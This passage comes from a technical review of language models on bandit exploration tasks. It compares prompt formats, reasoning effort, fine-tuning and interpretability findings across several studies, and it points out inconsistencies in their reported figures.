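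Some prompts show more clearly which options are untried. In *DORA Explorer* (2026), the averages-and-counts prompt for five buttons gives an unpressed button a count of 0 and no average. In *Semantic Bandits*, when the arms' ordinal names pointed to the wrong arm, Qwen3-32B had tried an average of 1.0 different arms by the ninth turn with the full history and 1.7 with the summary.

### How the win-rate works

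Rewards in the 16 games have different scales, so Nie and colleagues compare agents in pairs. An agent here is a model together with its prompt and any extra training. For each game, they run a t-test on the two agents' total rewards, 30 for each agent, to check whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain. An agent wins if its average is significantly higher at the 5 percent level, and otherwise neither wins. An agent's win-rate is the share of these comparisons it wins, across all opponents and games.

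The paper gives the number of agents as 32 in one place and 34 in another. Its full list has 32 language-model agents plus UCB, so each agent is compared with 32 others in each of 16 games, for a total of 512 comparisons. All the published rates are consistent with fractions of 512 (own calculation).

The win-rate doesn't reflect the size of a win. In a hard win-or-lose game with five arms and 200 rounds, always playing the best arm earns 40 more wins on average than never playing it. If luck is the only source of variation, a lead of about 3.6 wins is significant (own calculation) and counts as much as a lead of 40. The win-rate also doesn't distinguish ties from losses, so several equally good agents lower each other's rates.

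The rate also depends on the opponents. Fourteen of the 32 language-model agents run on the two Gemma models, so a stronger agent that beat those 14 in every game, and no others, would reach 44 percent. An agent exactly as good as all its opponents would still win about 2.5 percent of its comparisons by chance.

### Results with fixed payoffs

These are the win-rates, in percent, over the 16 simple bandits:

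| | Gemma-2B | Gemma-9B | Flash | Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw history | 7.6 | 10.5 | 27.7 | 45.5 |
| Summarized history | 10.5 | 5.3 | 34.8 | 60.0 |
| Algorithm-guided support | 4.9 | 4.1 | 32.2 | 59.6 |

UCB, on the same scale, reaches 90.6.

Pro wins 307 comparisons with the table and 233 with the list. Adding the bonus to the table doesn't help, since Pro then wins 305. Flash shows the same pattern with a smaller gain. Gemma-9B wins only half as often with the table as with the list, and slightly less often again with the bonus. Gemma-2B gains 15 wins from the table, then loses 29 when the bonus is added. Both Gemma models do worst with the guided prompt, which combines the table and the bonus.

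An agent that made UCB's choices by adding the two numbers would win at least 87 percent of its comparisons, because UCB has 464 wins and at most 16 of them can be against the agent that adopts its choices (own calculation). Pro had both numbers in its prompt and won 60 percent. The program had already supplied the estimates and their uncertainty, so the gap must come from what the model does with them, including whether it recognizes what the two columns are for. A prompt that spelled out the addition, or left room for written reasoning, might have closed part of the gap.

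Nie and colleagues suggest that the support matters most when there are many arms. Splitting the games by size bears this out for Flash but not for Pro:

| | Flash, raw | Flash, guided | Pro, raw | Pro, guided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 arms | 33.6 | 26.6 | 48.0 | 67.6 |
| 20 arms | 21.9 | 37.9 | 43.0 | 51.6 |

With five arms, guidance makes Flash worse. It helps Pro with both five and twenty arms, but more than twice as much with five. A long list is evidently harder for Flash to use than a short one, but Pro's difficulty with the list doesn't seem to come mainly from the number of arms.

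Worked examples helped Flash more than the bonus did. Nie and colleagues put five sample runs of UCB into the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Flash's win-rate rose to 50.2 with tabular examples. Nie and colleagues label that table algorithm-guided in the main results but summarized in the appendix, so the win-rate without examples was either 32.2 or 34.8. Flash improved in either case. Its win-rate stayed at 27.5 with raw-list examples. So Flash made better use of the same kind of table once the prompt showed what UCB does with one. Pro did slightly worse with examples in either format. Nie and colleagues suspect that hand-made examples disrupt the larger model's reasoning, though the printed prompts leave it little room to reason.

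### Shares of the best and the least-played arm

Win-rates don't show how an agent falls short of UCB. For the win-or-lose games, Nie and colleagues also tracked the share of plays that went to the best arm and the share that went to the least-played arm. The paper calls the second measure MinFrac, but the reported values reach 82 percent, which is impossible for the least-played of several arms. They make sense only as K · MinFrac, in percent, where K is the number of arms.

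| | Best arm, by round 100 | Best arm, by round 1,000 | K · MinFrac, by round 100 | K · MinFrac, by round 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCB | 32.7 | 65.0 | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Pro, summarized | 15.1 | 23.5 | 79.0 | 10.5 |
| Pro, guided | 11.9 | 23.9 | 73.8 | 9.5 |
| Flash, summarized | 9.3 | 10.7 | 10.2 | 1.1 |
| Flash, guided | 14.4 | 16.8 | 11.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-9B, summarized | 5.8 | 8.0 | 6.9 | 16.5 |
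| Gemma-9B, guided | 6.6 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 22.9 |

Flash settles on one arm almost at once, usually the wrong one. The least-played arm's share of plays falls about tenfold as the number of rounds grows tenfold, so that arm is almost never played after round 100. The bonus column, meant to send the agent back to neglected arms, hardly changes this.

Pro starts out much more like UCB, spreading its plays nearly as widely in the first hundred rounds. But between rounds 250 and 1,000 it plays the best arm about a quarter of the time, with no upward trend, whereas UCB reaches 72 percent in the last 250 rounds (own calculations from the running shares). Gemma-9B plays its arms more evenly as the game goes on. With guidance, its share of plays on the best arm ends at 6.6 percent, not far above the 5 percent expected from random choice among twenty arms.

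Two of these figures are inconsistent. If UCB's least-played arm out of twenty had 82 percent of an equal share at round 100, the best arm could have received at most 22 percent of the plays, but the table gives 32.7 percent. The two measures may average over different games. Trends within each measure are more reliable than comparisons between them.

Nie and colleagues also fitted a curve to each agent's regret, with one term that grows like a power of $\ln T$ and another, $\beta T$, that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A good agent's curve should have no $\beta T$ term. Pro comes close to this with either the summary or the guidance, and the Gemma models don't. Far fewer models manage it in the hard games. Pro's favorable fit is hard to reconcile with its flat best-arm share, because an agent that keeps missing the best arm in three rounds out of four has regret that grows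 linearly.

### Guidance for a task with changing users

In a contextual bandit, payoffs also depend on a description that changes every round. BanditBench's version is a film recommender with 10 or 30 films and 200 rounds. Each round has a new user, described by age, occupation, place of residence and five numbers that encode the user's tastes. The agent recommends one film and sees a rating out of 5. Nie and colleagues built these ratings from real ones so that each film's rating is a weighted sum of the five numbers.

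No simple table of averages fits this task, so they compared only the raw list and algorithm-guided support. The guidance comes from LinUCB, a version of UCB for payoffs of this kind. For every film it fits a regression from users' numbers to ratings. If $x$ holds the current user's five numbers, $\hat\theta_a$ the fitted weights for film $a$, and the rows of $D_a$ the numbers of the earlier users who got that film, then the film's total is

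$$x^{\top}\hat\theta_a + \alpha\sqrt{x^{\top}(D_a^{\top}D_a + I)^{-1}x}.$$

The first term is the estimated value and the second the bonus. A program works out both terms for each film and writes them into the prompt, which still contains the raw list of past users and ratings. With so much of the work done, the win-rates rise steeply:

| | Flash | Pro | LinUCB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw history | 0.0 | 7.1 | |
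| Algorithm-guided support | 46.4 | 64.3 | |
| The algorithm itself | | | 96.4 |

These percentages come from only 28 comparisons (14 opponents in two games). Pro goes from 2 wins to 18, and LinUCB has 27 (own calculation). Pro's gain is still far larger than any in the simple bandits, where its best gain over the raw list was 14.5 points.

In the printed example, one user rates *The Silence of the Lambs* 4.12 out of 5. For a later user with somewhat similar tastes, the prompt lists an estimated value of 0.005 for the film and a bonus of 0.017. The estimate is so small because the numbers describing users are small and the regression shrinks its weights towards zero, so it can be used to rank films but not to predict a rating.

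All ten films have the same bonus to three decimals, including those that earlier users rated. With user numbers of this size, even 200 recommendations of one film would lower its bonus by less than a tenth (own calculation). LinUCB therefore chooses almost entirely by the estimates here, and the bonus gives the model almost no reason to prefer one film over another. If the example is typical, the gain came from giving the models a finished regression. In the simple bandits, where the table already included the averages, adding a bonus had not helped them.

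### A list corrected for how often the agent chose each arm

The reweighted list that Park and colleagues used keeps an entry for every round but changes the numbers. Their model answers with a probability for each arm, and a program draws the arm. If the draw falls on arm $a$, which had probability $\pi_t(a)$, and the loss is $\ell_t(a)$, the prompt shows

$$\hat\ell_t(a) = \frac{\ell_t(a)}{\pi_t(a)}$$

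for that arm and 0 for all the others. The technique is known as importance weighting. Suppose that red had a probability of 0.2 and the press loses, which counts as a loss of 1. The prompt then shows a loss of 5 for red, as if this press stood for five. On average the correction comes out exactly right, since a loss of 5 that appears one time in five averages to 1.

Over many rounds, the weighted losses of an arm add up to an estimate of what the agent would have lost by pressing it every time. Take the three buttons again, with win probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8, and an agent that keeps the same choice probabilities for 100 rounds:

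| | blue | green | red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choice probability | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Expected losses seen | 24 | 10 | 4 |
| Entry for each loss | 1.67 | 5 | 5 |
| Expected weighted total | 40 | 50 | 20 |

Without the weights, blue looks worst because the agent pressed it so often, and a button it never pressed would show no losses. The weighted totals rank the buttons correctly, but they are noisy. A loss of 1 on a button with a probability of 0.02 appears as 50, and the number alone doesn't show that it came from a single unlucky press. The model also still has to add up the entries, which it wouldn't have to do with a table of averages.

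Park and colleagues compared weighted and unweighted lists on the hard bandit of Krishnamurthy and colleagues:

| | Median reward | Suffix failures | K · MinFrac |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, weighted | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4, unweighted | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o, weighted | 0.475 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o, unweighted | 0.455 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

For GPT-4, the weights reduce the spread of choices from 0.38 to the level of Thompson sampling (0.28). Park and colleagues count the unweighted 0.38 as a uniform-like failure, but it is only slightly above the 0.33 of the prompt that succeeded in the earlier experiment, and the median reward is the same with and without the weights.

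For GPT-4o, the weights remove the suffix failures, but the model plays its least-played arm hardly more often than before. The weights thus correct opposite faults in the two models. If an unweighted record makes rarely played arms look better than they are, that could explain why GPT-4 spreads its choices, but not why GPT-4o abandons the best arm.

A weighted list also remains usable when payoffs change over time, because it keeps the rounds in order. Park and colleagues tested this over 25 rounds, measuring regret against the best arm of each round instead of the best arm overall. When the losses changed gradually, GPT-4 had an average regret of 21.4, compared with 37.6 and 36.4 for two standard algorithms that periodically discard their history. When the losses flipped abruptly at three points, GPT-4's regret was 35.9 and its advantage nearly disappeared. The tests did not include a list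 without the weights, so GPT-4's lead under gradual change may come more from the order of the rounds than from the weights.

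## Estimating payoffs from a raw list

Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggested that a model might play badly from a raw list either because it can't calculate the averages or because it can but doesn't unless asked. Replacing the list with a table can't show which explanation is right, because the model would no longer have to calculate anything in either case. Developers need a program to do the calculation if the model can't, but if it can, they may only need to change the prompt or give it more room to reason.

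*Belief-State Engine* (2026), a proposal for agents that see only part of their situation, takes an extreme version of the first view: "No amount of reasoning over raw text recovers what Bayesian conditioning gives automatically." This is too strong for a bandit with fixed win probabilities, where Bayesian conditioning needs only a correct tally of wins and losses. Whether models write correct tallies has to be tested.

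One way to test whether a model can compute average payoffs from a raw list is to ask it which arm has the best average. If it can't compute them, it will answer wrongly, and more often as the list grows. If it answers correctly but plays badly from the same kind of list, then during play it either doesn't compute the averages or doesn't use them well. The reasoning it writes before a choice can help show which.

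The two explanations overlap somewhat, because what a model can compute depends on how much it is allowed to write. A model that must answer with a single word has to do all the counting in the fixed number of processing steps that produce that word, while a model that can write more can go through the list entry by entry.

### Asking for the best average

Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested this directly with what they call exploit puzzles, in which the model reads a history of $T$ rounds with five buttons and has to name the button with the highest average. One button, picked at random, wins with probability $1/2 + \Delta/2$ and the other four with probability $1/2 - \Delta/2$. For each history length, they generated ten puzzles at each of ten values of $\Delta$ between 0 and 0.5. The prompts used either the buttons story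 or the advertising story, with or without chain of thought.

An answer counts as correct if it matches the averages in the list, even if unlucky draws make those averages differ from the true probabilities. The instruction also gives the decision rule, so a model that follows it can only go wrong by miscounting or by comparing the counts incorrectly. The puzzle therefore tests almost only the estimation step.

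GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly, and they tended to get worse with longer histories and smaller gaps between the two best averages. GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model that Harris and Slivkins added in the 2026 revision, solved every puzzle correctly at every history length.

Sloppy counting would explain why small gaps are hard, but it less easily explains why the older models do worse with longer lists. With five equally good buttons, the best average leads the second best by about 0.11 after ten rounds and 0.03 after a hundred, or about one win in the short list and three in the long one (own calculation). When one button really is better, its lead in wins grows even faster. Occasional mistakes on single entries partly cancel out, so they should do no more harm in the longer list. The older models' decline therefore suggests more serious errors, such as skipping parts of the list or relying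 on an overall impression of it.

*RefactorBench* (2025), a benchmark for code-editing agents, includes a test with a similar result. A language model in the role of a web agent had to track a user's preferences in 15 categories while it acted. Over 125 runs, its failures to reconstruct the current state grew roughly in proportion to the number of actions taken.

Inability is part of the explanation for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which is all that Harris and Slivkins claim. This is consistent with the earlier results, in which GPT-4 with the basic raw-list prompt chose the best-looking button in only about half of the rounds, as expected of a model that often misjudges which button looks best. But miscounting alone doesn't explain suffix failures, because an agent that miscounts at random will sometimes go back to a neglected button by mistake.

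GPT-5-mini's perfect score shows that it can compare payoffs from a raw list, at least with five buttons and the history lengths tested. It doesn't show that the model would compute averages without being asked. The puzzles are also easier than the list from a real run because every round shows the rewards of all five buttons. Each button therefore has the same number of entries, so the model can compare total wins without dividing. It also never has to explore or judge how reliable an average is.

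The skill is still useful. A program could press every button equally often and then hand the list to GPT-5-mini, which would pick the same button as an exact calculation. Harris and Slivkins note that their scores translate directly into the regret of such an agent, known as explore-then-commit. (Their puzzles in which payoffs depend on a context are harder, and no model solved those reliably at larger sizes.)

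### Low and high reasoning effort

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing models that are not asked for a count. Its game has four buttons that light up red or green. One is red 90 percent of the time and the others 50 percent, and the player knows these figures but not which button is the biased one. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with up to three buttons unavailable at random in each round, and then names the one biased towards red. The models see a raw list with one line per round, and the final prompt asks for a judgment "based on all observed colors" without mentioning counts or averages.

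The presses earn nothing, so this isn't a standard bandit. The separation has an advantage, though, because it lets the researchers score the gathering of evidence and the reading of it separately. They calculate three success rates:

- $S^*$, for a player that presses and judges optimally;
- $S_{\text{ideal}}$, for a player that takes over the model's own presses but judges them optimally;
- $S$, for the model itself.

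The sampling loss is $S^* - S_{\text{ideal}}$ and the inference loss is $S_{\text{ideal}} - S$. The inference loss comes almost entirely from the estimation step, because the only step left after estimating is to name the most likely button. The optimal player succeeds in 67.8 percent of games.

Guiomar and colleagues ran eight reasoning models at low and high effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before answering. For comparison, 46 people played 100 games each. These are the losses in percentage points for five of the models, with the average over all eight (the low-effort averages are own calculations):

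| | Inference loss, low effort | Inference loss, high effort | Sampling loss, low effort | Sampling loss, high effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 1.9 | 7.3 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4 | 1.2 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.8 | 2.2 | 7.4 | 4.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8 | 2.5 | 7.6 | 4.8 |
| Grok 3 mini | 1.7 | 2.0 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Average of eight | 13.9 | 2.9 | 8.0 | 5.1 |

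The human players lost 5.8 points to inference and 1.5 to sampling. At high effort, most of the models draw better inferences from the evidence than people do but gather it less well. Reasoning removes about four fifths of the models' inference loss and a little over a third of their sampling loss. The paper stresses the absolute reductions, 10.9 points for inference and 3.0 for sampling, which exaggerate the contrast because the sampling loss was smaller to begin with.

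Longer lists also no longer hurt models at high effort. From 2-round games to 15-round games, these models gain an average of 40 percentage points, nearly as much as the optimal player, who goes from 41.7 to 83.4 percent. Models that had to answer with a single word gain about 3 points.

A sample game shows what changes. The model is gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, and the list after 15 rounds comes to this:

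| Button | Presses | Red | Share of red | Chance of being the biased one (own calculation) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 44% |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 14% |
| C | 7 | 5 | 0.71 | 29% |
| D | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 14% |

At low effort, the model reasons only that it saw C twice, both times red, so C is likely biased. The list has seven presses of C, two of them green, so the model evidently used only the first two lines. At high effort, the same model copies out all 15 rounds, tallies each button correctly, rechecks the tally, and picks A, the right answer.

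The second explanation applies here. The weights and the list are the same in both cases and neither prompt asks for a tally, but the model makes one at higher effort. This is only one game, but Guiomar and colleagues present the traces as representative, and the drop in inference loss across the models also supports this explanation.

The high-effort trace also contains a mistake, though it is harmless here. The model hesitates over the small samples, then decides by the share of red alone. The correct weight for a button with $n$ presses, $w$ of them red, is $1.8^w \cdot 0.2^{\,n-w}$, which is the probability of its results if it is the biased button divided by their probability if it isn't. The share of red ranks a button with one red in one press above a button with nine in ten, although the correct weight favors the second button by about 22 to 1. The model counted correctly but didn't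 use the number of presses in its decision, much like GPT-4 when it read the table without reasoning.

Guiomar and colleagues also fitted a model of behavior that estimates how much weight a player gives to early and late rounds. A correct tally weights all rounds equally. Weak players were often stubborn, relying mainly on early evidence, or forgetful, relying mainly on recent evidence. At high effort, the language models usually weighted the rounds more equally.

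### Whole runs with only the list

Standard bandits are harder than these games because every press counts towards the total reward and the model has to find out how good the arms are without being told the possible probabilities. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, ran whole games of this kind, with past choices and rewards listed in JSON. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 with and without chain of thought, as well as the reasoning models o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. They compared the results with UCB, Thompson sampling, ε-Greedy and data from human players.

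| | Two arms, fixed payoffs | Four arms, drifting payoffs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rounds per game | 10 | 300 |
| Games per model and setting | 300 | 15 |
| Human players | 45 | 31 |
| Models without reasoning | regret similar to humans | regret grows much faster than for humans |
| Models with reasoning | exploration of uncertain arms near or above human levels | regret near human levels in some cases, too little exploration of uncertain arms |

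The two-armed game requires very little estimation. The arms' average payoffs typically differ by far more than the noise in a single reward, so pressing each arm once identifies the better one about 90 percent of the time (own calculation). The list is also short, with only ten entries after ten rounds. Success in this game is therefore little evidence that a model can estimate payoffs from a hundred-round list of wins and losses.

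In the four-armed game, each arm's average payoff wanders over time. The latest reward from an arm is a fairly good guide to its current value, so a player mainly has to remember when it last tried each arm and what it got. Humans had lower regret than both the models and the standard algorithms. The models erred by rarely going back to arms they hadn't tried for a while. Even with chain of thought, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 tended to avoid uncertain arms.

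Zhang and colleagues describe the players' strategies with a formula in which the probability of choosing arm $k$ is proportional to

$$\exp\{\beta\,[Q_k + \phi S_k + \rho\, I_k]\}.$$

Here $Q_k$ is the arm's estimated value, $S_k$ is the uncertainty of that estimate, and $I_k$ is 1 if the player chose the arm in the last round and 0 otherwise. A high $\phi$ means the player seeks out uncertain arms (directed exploration), and a low $\beta$ means the player's choices are erratic (random exploration). Reasoning generally raised $\phi$ and made choices less random in most models and in both games.

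However, the formula cannot show whether a model estimates well, because a program computes $Q_k$ and $S_k$ from the model's history with a standard statistical filter, and the fit assumes the model has the same estimates. If a model misreads its list and picks an arm it mistakes for the best, the fit treats the choice as random. Some of the apparent drop in random exploration may therefore be a drop in reading errors. The results of Guiomar and colleagues make that plausible, since reasoning helped mainly with reading the evidence.

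In *TextBandit* (Lim, Damerla and colleagues, 2025), language models read a list of lines such as "Slot machine 1 won" and answer with a number, without any written reasoning. Over 25 rounds and 500 runs, the small open model Qwen3-4B chose the best arm 89.2 percent of the time, compared with 51.1 percent for Thompson sampling and 37.5 percent for the larger Qwen3-8B.

These figures are unreliable. Qwen3-4B's reported total reward is 11,150 over 12,500 rounds, but an arm that wins 65 percent of the time would pay about 8,125. Since 11,150 is exactly 89.2 percent of 12,500, the reward column seems to count choices of the best arm instead of wins. The random baseline should pick the better of two arms half the time, but the paper reports 31.8 percent, close to the average for games with two, three, four and five arms. If the models' figures come from two-armed games alone, they can't be meaningfully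 compared with the baselines.

None of these studies tested a 2026 frontier model on a full standard bandit task with only the raw list, and none repeated the 2024 experiment's hard five-armed game with a reasoning model for at least a hundred rounds. Such models would probably estimate payoffs much better than GPT-4 did, since GPT-5-mini can identify the best average and high-effort models tally short lists, but these results don't show how often they would get stuck.

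### Summaries that the model writes itself

A model that can tally could also keep its own table and update it after each round, without an outside program. *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on other tasks. At each step, the model receives its previous summary, its last action and the result, and writes a new summary. It then chooses an action from the new summary alone. For comparison, the same models also played with the full history alone, and with the full history plus their summaries.

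The tasks were the word game Wordle, the code-breaking game Mastermind, two guessing games played by asking questions, and a customer-service task in which the agent has to diagnose a fault. Each had 40 instances. Models often did worse with their own summaries than with the full history. Success fell by up to 50 percent for DeepSeek-V3, 58 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 17 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models also generally did worse with the summaries alone than with the summaries and history together, so the summaries probably left out information from the history.

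Lidayan and colleagues read the summaries and found two main kinds of error. Models sometimes drew a wrong conclusion from a new result, such as assuming that the secret code couldn't repeat a digit, and sometimes recorded events that had never happened. A model carried these errors into later steps. It corrected itself if a later result contradicted the summary, but by then it might have wasted too many turns. A model with the full history could detect the error earlier and work everything out again.

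It is uncertain how this would apply to a bandit, because none of the tasks was a bandit and no condition had a table computed outside the model. If a model makes a mistake in one percent of its entries, the chance that a running tally is still exactly right after 100 rounds is $0.99^{100}$, or 37 percent. A model that recounts the full list each round has the same chance of a correct count at round 100, but its mistakes don't carry over to later rounds, as they do in a running tally.

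One wrong entry among twenty plays of a bandit shifts an average by only 0.05, whereas one false deduction in Mastermind can rule out the true code. But later results in the bandit can't reveal the mistake, because any single win or loss is compatible with any tally.

Designers can keep both the raw history and a summary in the prompt. The forecasting agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) writes an updated probability and a summary of the evidence with every action. Its full version keeps all earlier results in the prompt, and a leaner version keeps only the latest result and the latest summary. A bandit version of the full design would let a model check its running table against the raw list, but the prompt would grow every round.

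Lidayan and colleagues also found that models with the full history often began their reasoning by describing what the history showed so far, without being prompted to. With a ready summary in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1 used 62 percent fewer reasoning tokens (word fragments) to choose an action, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used 19 percent fewer. These reasoning models were apparently doing some estimation from the full history and starting over at each step. Gemini 2.5 Pro's own summaries didn't always condense the history. In the two guessing games, it copied out every answer it had received, which recreated the raw list.

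### Values tracked inside the model

A model that writes no tally might still keep something like one in its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. An average can be updated without storing the whole list. If $Q$ is an arm's current average and a new reward $r$ arrives as its $n$-th play, the new average is

$$Q + \tfrac{1}{n}(r - Q).$$

In the earlier example, blue has an average of 0.67 over six plays. A win on the seventh differs from that by 0.33, and a seventh of 0.33 brings the average to 0.71, which is five wins in seven. The difference $r - Q$ is a prediction error. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, a standard method for tasks in which an action also leads to a new situation, extends it to

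$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a),$$

where $s$ is the situation in which the agent took action $a$, $s'$ is the new situation, $a'$ ranges over the actions available there, and $\gamma$ says how much future rewards count.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for these quantities in Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. They trained a sparse autoencoder for each of the model's 80 blocks, the layers that process the text in turn. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features, which are easier to interpret than the raw numbers.

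In the main task, the model chooses left or right twice and then receives a reward. The task runs for 30 episodes, and the choices in the first seven are random. Llama 3 70B often learned the best path, while the 8-billion-parameter version performed at about chance. Q-learning, a form of TD learning, fitted the larger model's choices better than a model based only on immediate rewards or one based only on repetition. Some autoencoder features tracked the values $Q$, and others tracked the error $\delta$. In the model's 34th block, the feature that best matched the error had a correlation of 0.58 with it.

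To test whether this feature affects the choices, Demircan and colleagues set it to zero while the model played. The model did significantly worse, and its choices fitted Q-learning less well. In the same block, zeroing the feature least related to the error did not reduce the fit. When they fixed the error feature at a strongly negative value, features in later blocks followed both the values and the errors less closely. Similar interventions also impaired the model in two other tasks: predicting the moves of a Q-learning agent in a grid and predicting the next step of a random walk on a network.

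This is causal evidence about the error signal, but less about the values. Nobody directly tested whether tracked values drive choices by raising the stored value of one option and checking whether the model then chose it. The control was also weak, because a feature unrelated to the error may do little in this task anyway.

The result is at most suggestive for bandits. Rewards in the main task had no randomness, so one visit to each end point revealed its payoff, and the model never had to average noisy results. The study also didn't look for anything corresponding to the number of plays. A model could keep good running averages without any measure of how uncertain they are.

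Guiomar and colleagues examined gpt-oss-20b's activations for signs that its judgment was changing. In one game, the evidence shifted from favoring button C to favoring button A around round 11. At high effort, the activations moved from the pattern typical of choosing C to the one typical of choosing A, and settled there by round 14. At low effort, they stayed near the C pattern to the end. The researchers call this evidence correlational, and they did not intervene on the activations. They also measured only the last five tokens of the model's reasoning. The model may already have written down its answer by then, so the activations may reflect the finished choice instead of the estimates behind it.

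## Choosing an arm once the statistics are correct

GPT-4 was almost perfectly greedy when it had a bare table, and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell well short of UCB even with both of UCB's numbers in its prompt. These earlier results count against one interpretation of the 2024 experiment, that GPT-4 carries out a good policy once a program has supplied the inference, and so the decision step is the easy part.

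With fixed payoffs, an agent that reads a correct table has to prefer arms with high averages but also spend some rounds on arms with few plays, especially those with none. A model can be good at one of these and bad at the other, and total regret doesn't show which one it is bad at.

### Correct UCB values, greedy choices

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested whether a model acts on UCB values it has calculated itself. They gave Gemma2 27B, an open model from Google, a raw list of button presses and rewards. They told it to write out the UCB algorithm, count the presses of each button, compute the averages and UCB values, and then choose accordingly. It could write up to 2,048 tokens per choice, eight times the paper's usual limit. It played 64 bandits for 50 steps each, for a total of 3,200 choices.

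A program recalculated the UCB values from the same history. The researchers counted the written reasoning as correct if its highest-valued button was also the one with the highest true value. They did not require exact numbers, because the model often slipped on logarithms and square roots. They then sorted the choices into three groups:

- optimal, if the model pressed the button with the highest UCB value;
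- greedy, if it pressed the button with the highest UCB value among those tried so far, and this was not the optimal one;
- other.

The model's reasoning was correct in 87 percent of cases (89 in the appendix). Schmied and colleagues report that after correct reasoning, the model made the greedy choice 58 percent of the time and the optimal one 21 percent, but their introduction gives 64 percent for greedy. The denominator may explain part of the discrepancy. A caption describes the 87 percent as the sum of one row of a grid, and if 58 and 21 are entries in that row, they are shares of all choices. Greedy choices would then make up 67 percent of those that followed correct reasoning, and optimal ones 24 percent (own calculation). Under any of these readings, the model usually did not press the button that UCB selected, even after reasoning correctly, which Schmied and colleagues call the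 knowing-doing gap.

The definition of "greedy" limits what the result shows. UCB gives an untried button an infinite value, so it always tries new buttons first. Once the agent has tried every button, the best of the tried buttons is the best of all, so choosing it counts as optimal rather than greedy. The greedy choices must therefore have happened while some button was still untried. The gap reflects only whether the model tries new buttons, not whether it returns to a button with two presses when another has twenty.

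The scoring may also overstate the "knowing". The appendix does not explain how it treats buttons with an infinite or undefined value. If it compared only the finite values, the model's reasoning could count as correct even if it never noted that an untried button should come next. Part of the gap would then be due to incomplete reasoning.

Other measurements in the paper support the narrower finding. With an ordinary request for reasoning, the 27B model tried an average of 6.5 of ten buttons in 50 steps and rarely tried a new one after about the tenth step. With twenty buttons, it tried nine. Without written reasoning, all three Gemma2 sizes (2B, 9B and 27B) tried only about a quarter of the ten buttons. When the buttons were named after numbers instead of colors, the 27B model tried almost nine of ten, although the names carry no information about the payoffs.

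The smallest model, Gemma2 2B, has a different problem. When the researchers took short random histories and repeated the last press up to 100 times, it chose the repeated button in up to 96 percent of cases, even when another button had given better rewards. The 27B model did this in only 14 percent of cases and mostly made the greedy choice instead. This copying is a decision error that a correct count wouldn't prevent.

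### Pressing every button once

Schmied and colleagues also compared seven ways of getting the models to explore, on bandits with ten arms. The simplest, which made the agent try every arm once at the start, improved play more than the other six, including one that added a table of counts and averages below the raw list. With this method, Gemma2 27B performed nearly as well as UCB.

The researchers conclude that models select well given enough information about the arms. This fits the finding about untried buttons, but a 50-step game is a weak test of that conclusion. The arms' average payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the best of ten leads the second best by 0.09 on average (own calculation). At the paper's medium noise level, a single reward has a standard deviation of 1. No agent can reliably find the best arm in 50 steps with that much noise, so low regret mostly reflects settling early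 on a decent one. Greedy can do that too, but the paper compares its models only with UCB and random choice. On the 2024 hard instance, pressing each arm once at the start did not keep Greedy from getting stuck.

### What reinforcement learning changed

The same researchers then fine-tuned the 2B and 9B models by reinforcement learning. Each model played bandits and wrote its reasoning before every choice, and training reinforced the reasoning and choices that were followed by higher rewards. Training ran for 30,000 updates on games drawn from a pool of 512 bandits.

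Regret fell for both model sizes. The 2B model's coverage of the ten buttons first dropped, then rose to about half, 12 points above where it started. The model also copied less in histories with up to ten repetitions, where the share of choices that went to the repeated button fell from 70 to 35 percent. That share stayed high in histories with many repetitions.

Half of the buttons is still poor coverage, but it rose to 70 percent, and regret fell further, when the training added a bonus of 1 for each button not yet tried in that game. Reward from the game alone evidently did little to encourage exploration, perhaps because trying a new button seldom raises the total reward within 50 noisy steps. Supervised training on games played by UCB worked better still, with regret comparable to UCB's whether or not the examples included the calculations. A small model can therefore carry out UCB's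 policy once its weights have been trained to do so.

According to the abstract, reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap. But the direct test of that gap used the 27B model, and only smaller models were fine-tuned. The evidence after training covers regret, coverage and copying. It is still unclear whether a fine-tuned model would act on its own correct UCB values more often.

### A correct table with misleading names

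In *Semantic Bandits* the prompt contains a summarized history, so the models have nothing to calculate. Each game has three arms and lasts ten turns. In the main test, the arms always pay 75, 50 and 25. The researchers varied the names of the arms and ran ten games per condition with two open models, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, and with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. They limited reasoning to 150 tokens for the open models and left it unlimited for Gemini.

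Regret is rescaled so that 0 means always choosing the best arm and 1 means always choosing the worst. An agent that plays each arm once and then stays with the best has a total regret of 0 + 25 + 50 = 75 out of a possible 500, which gives a score of 0.15, the same as UCB's.

| Names of the arms (bandit story) | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1-32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
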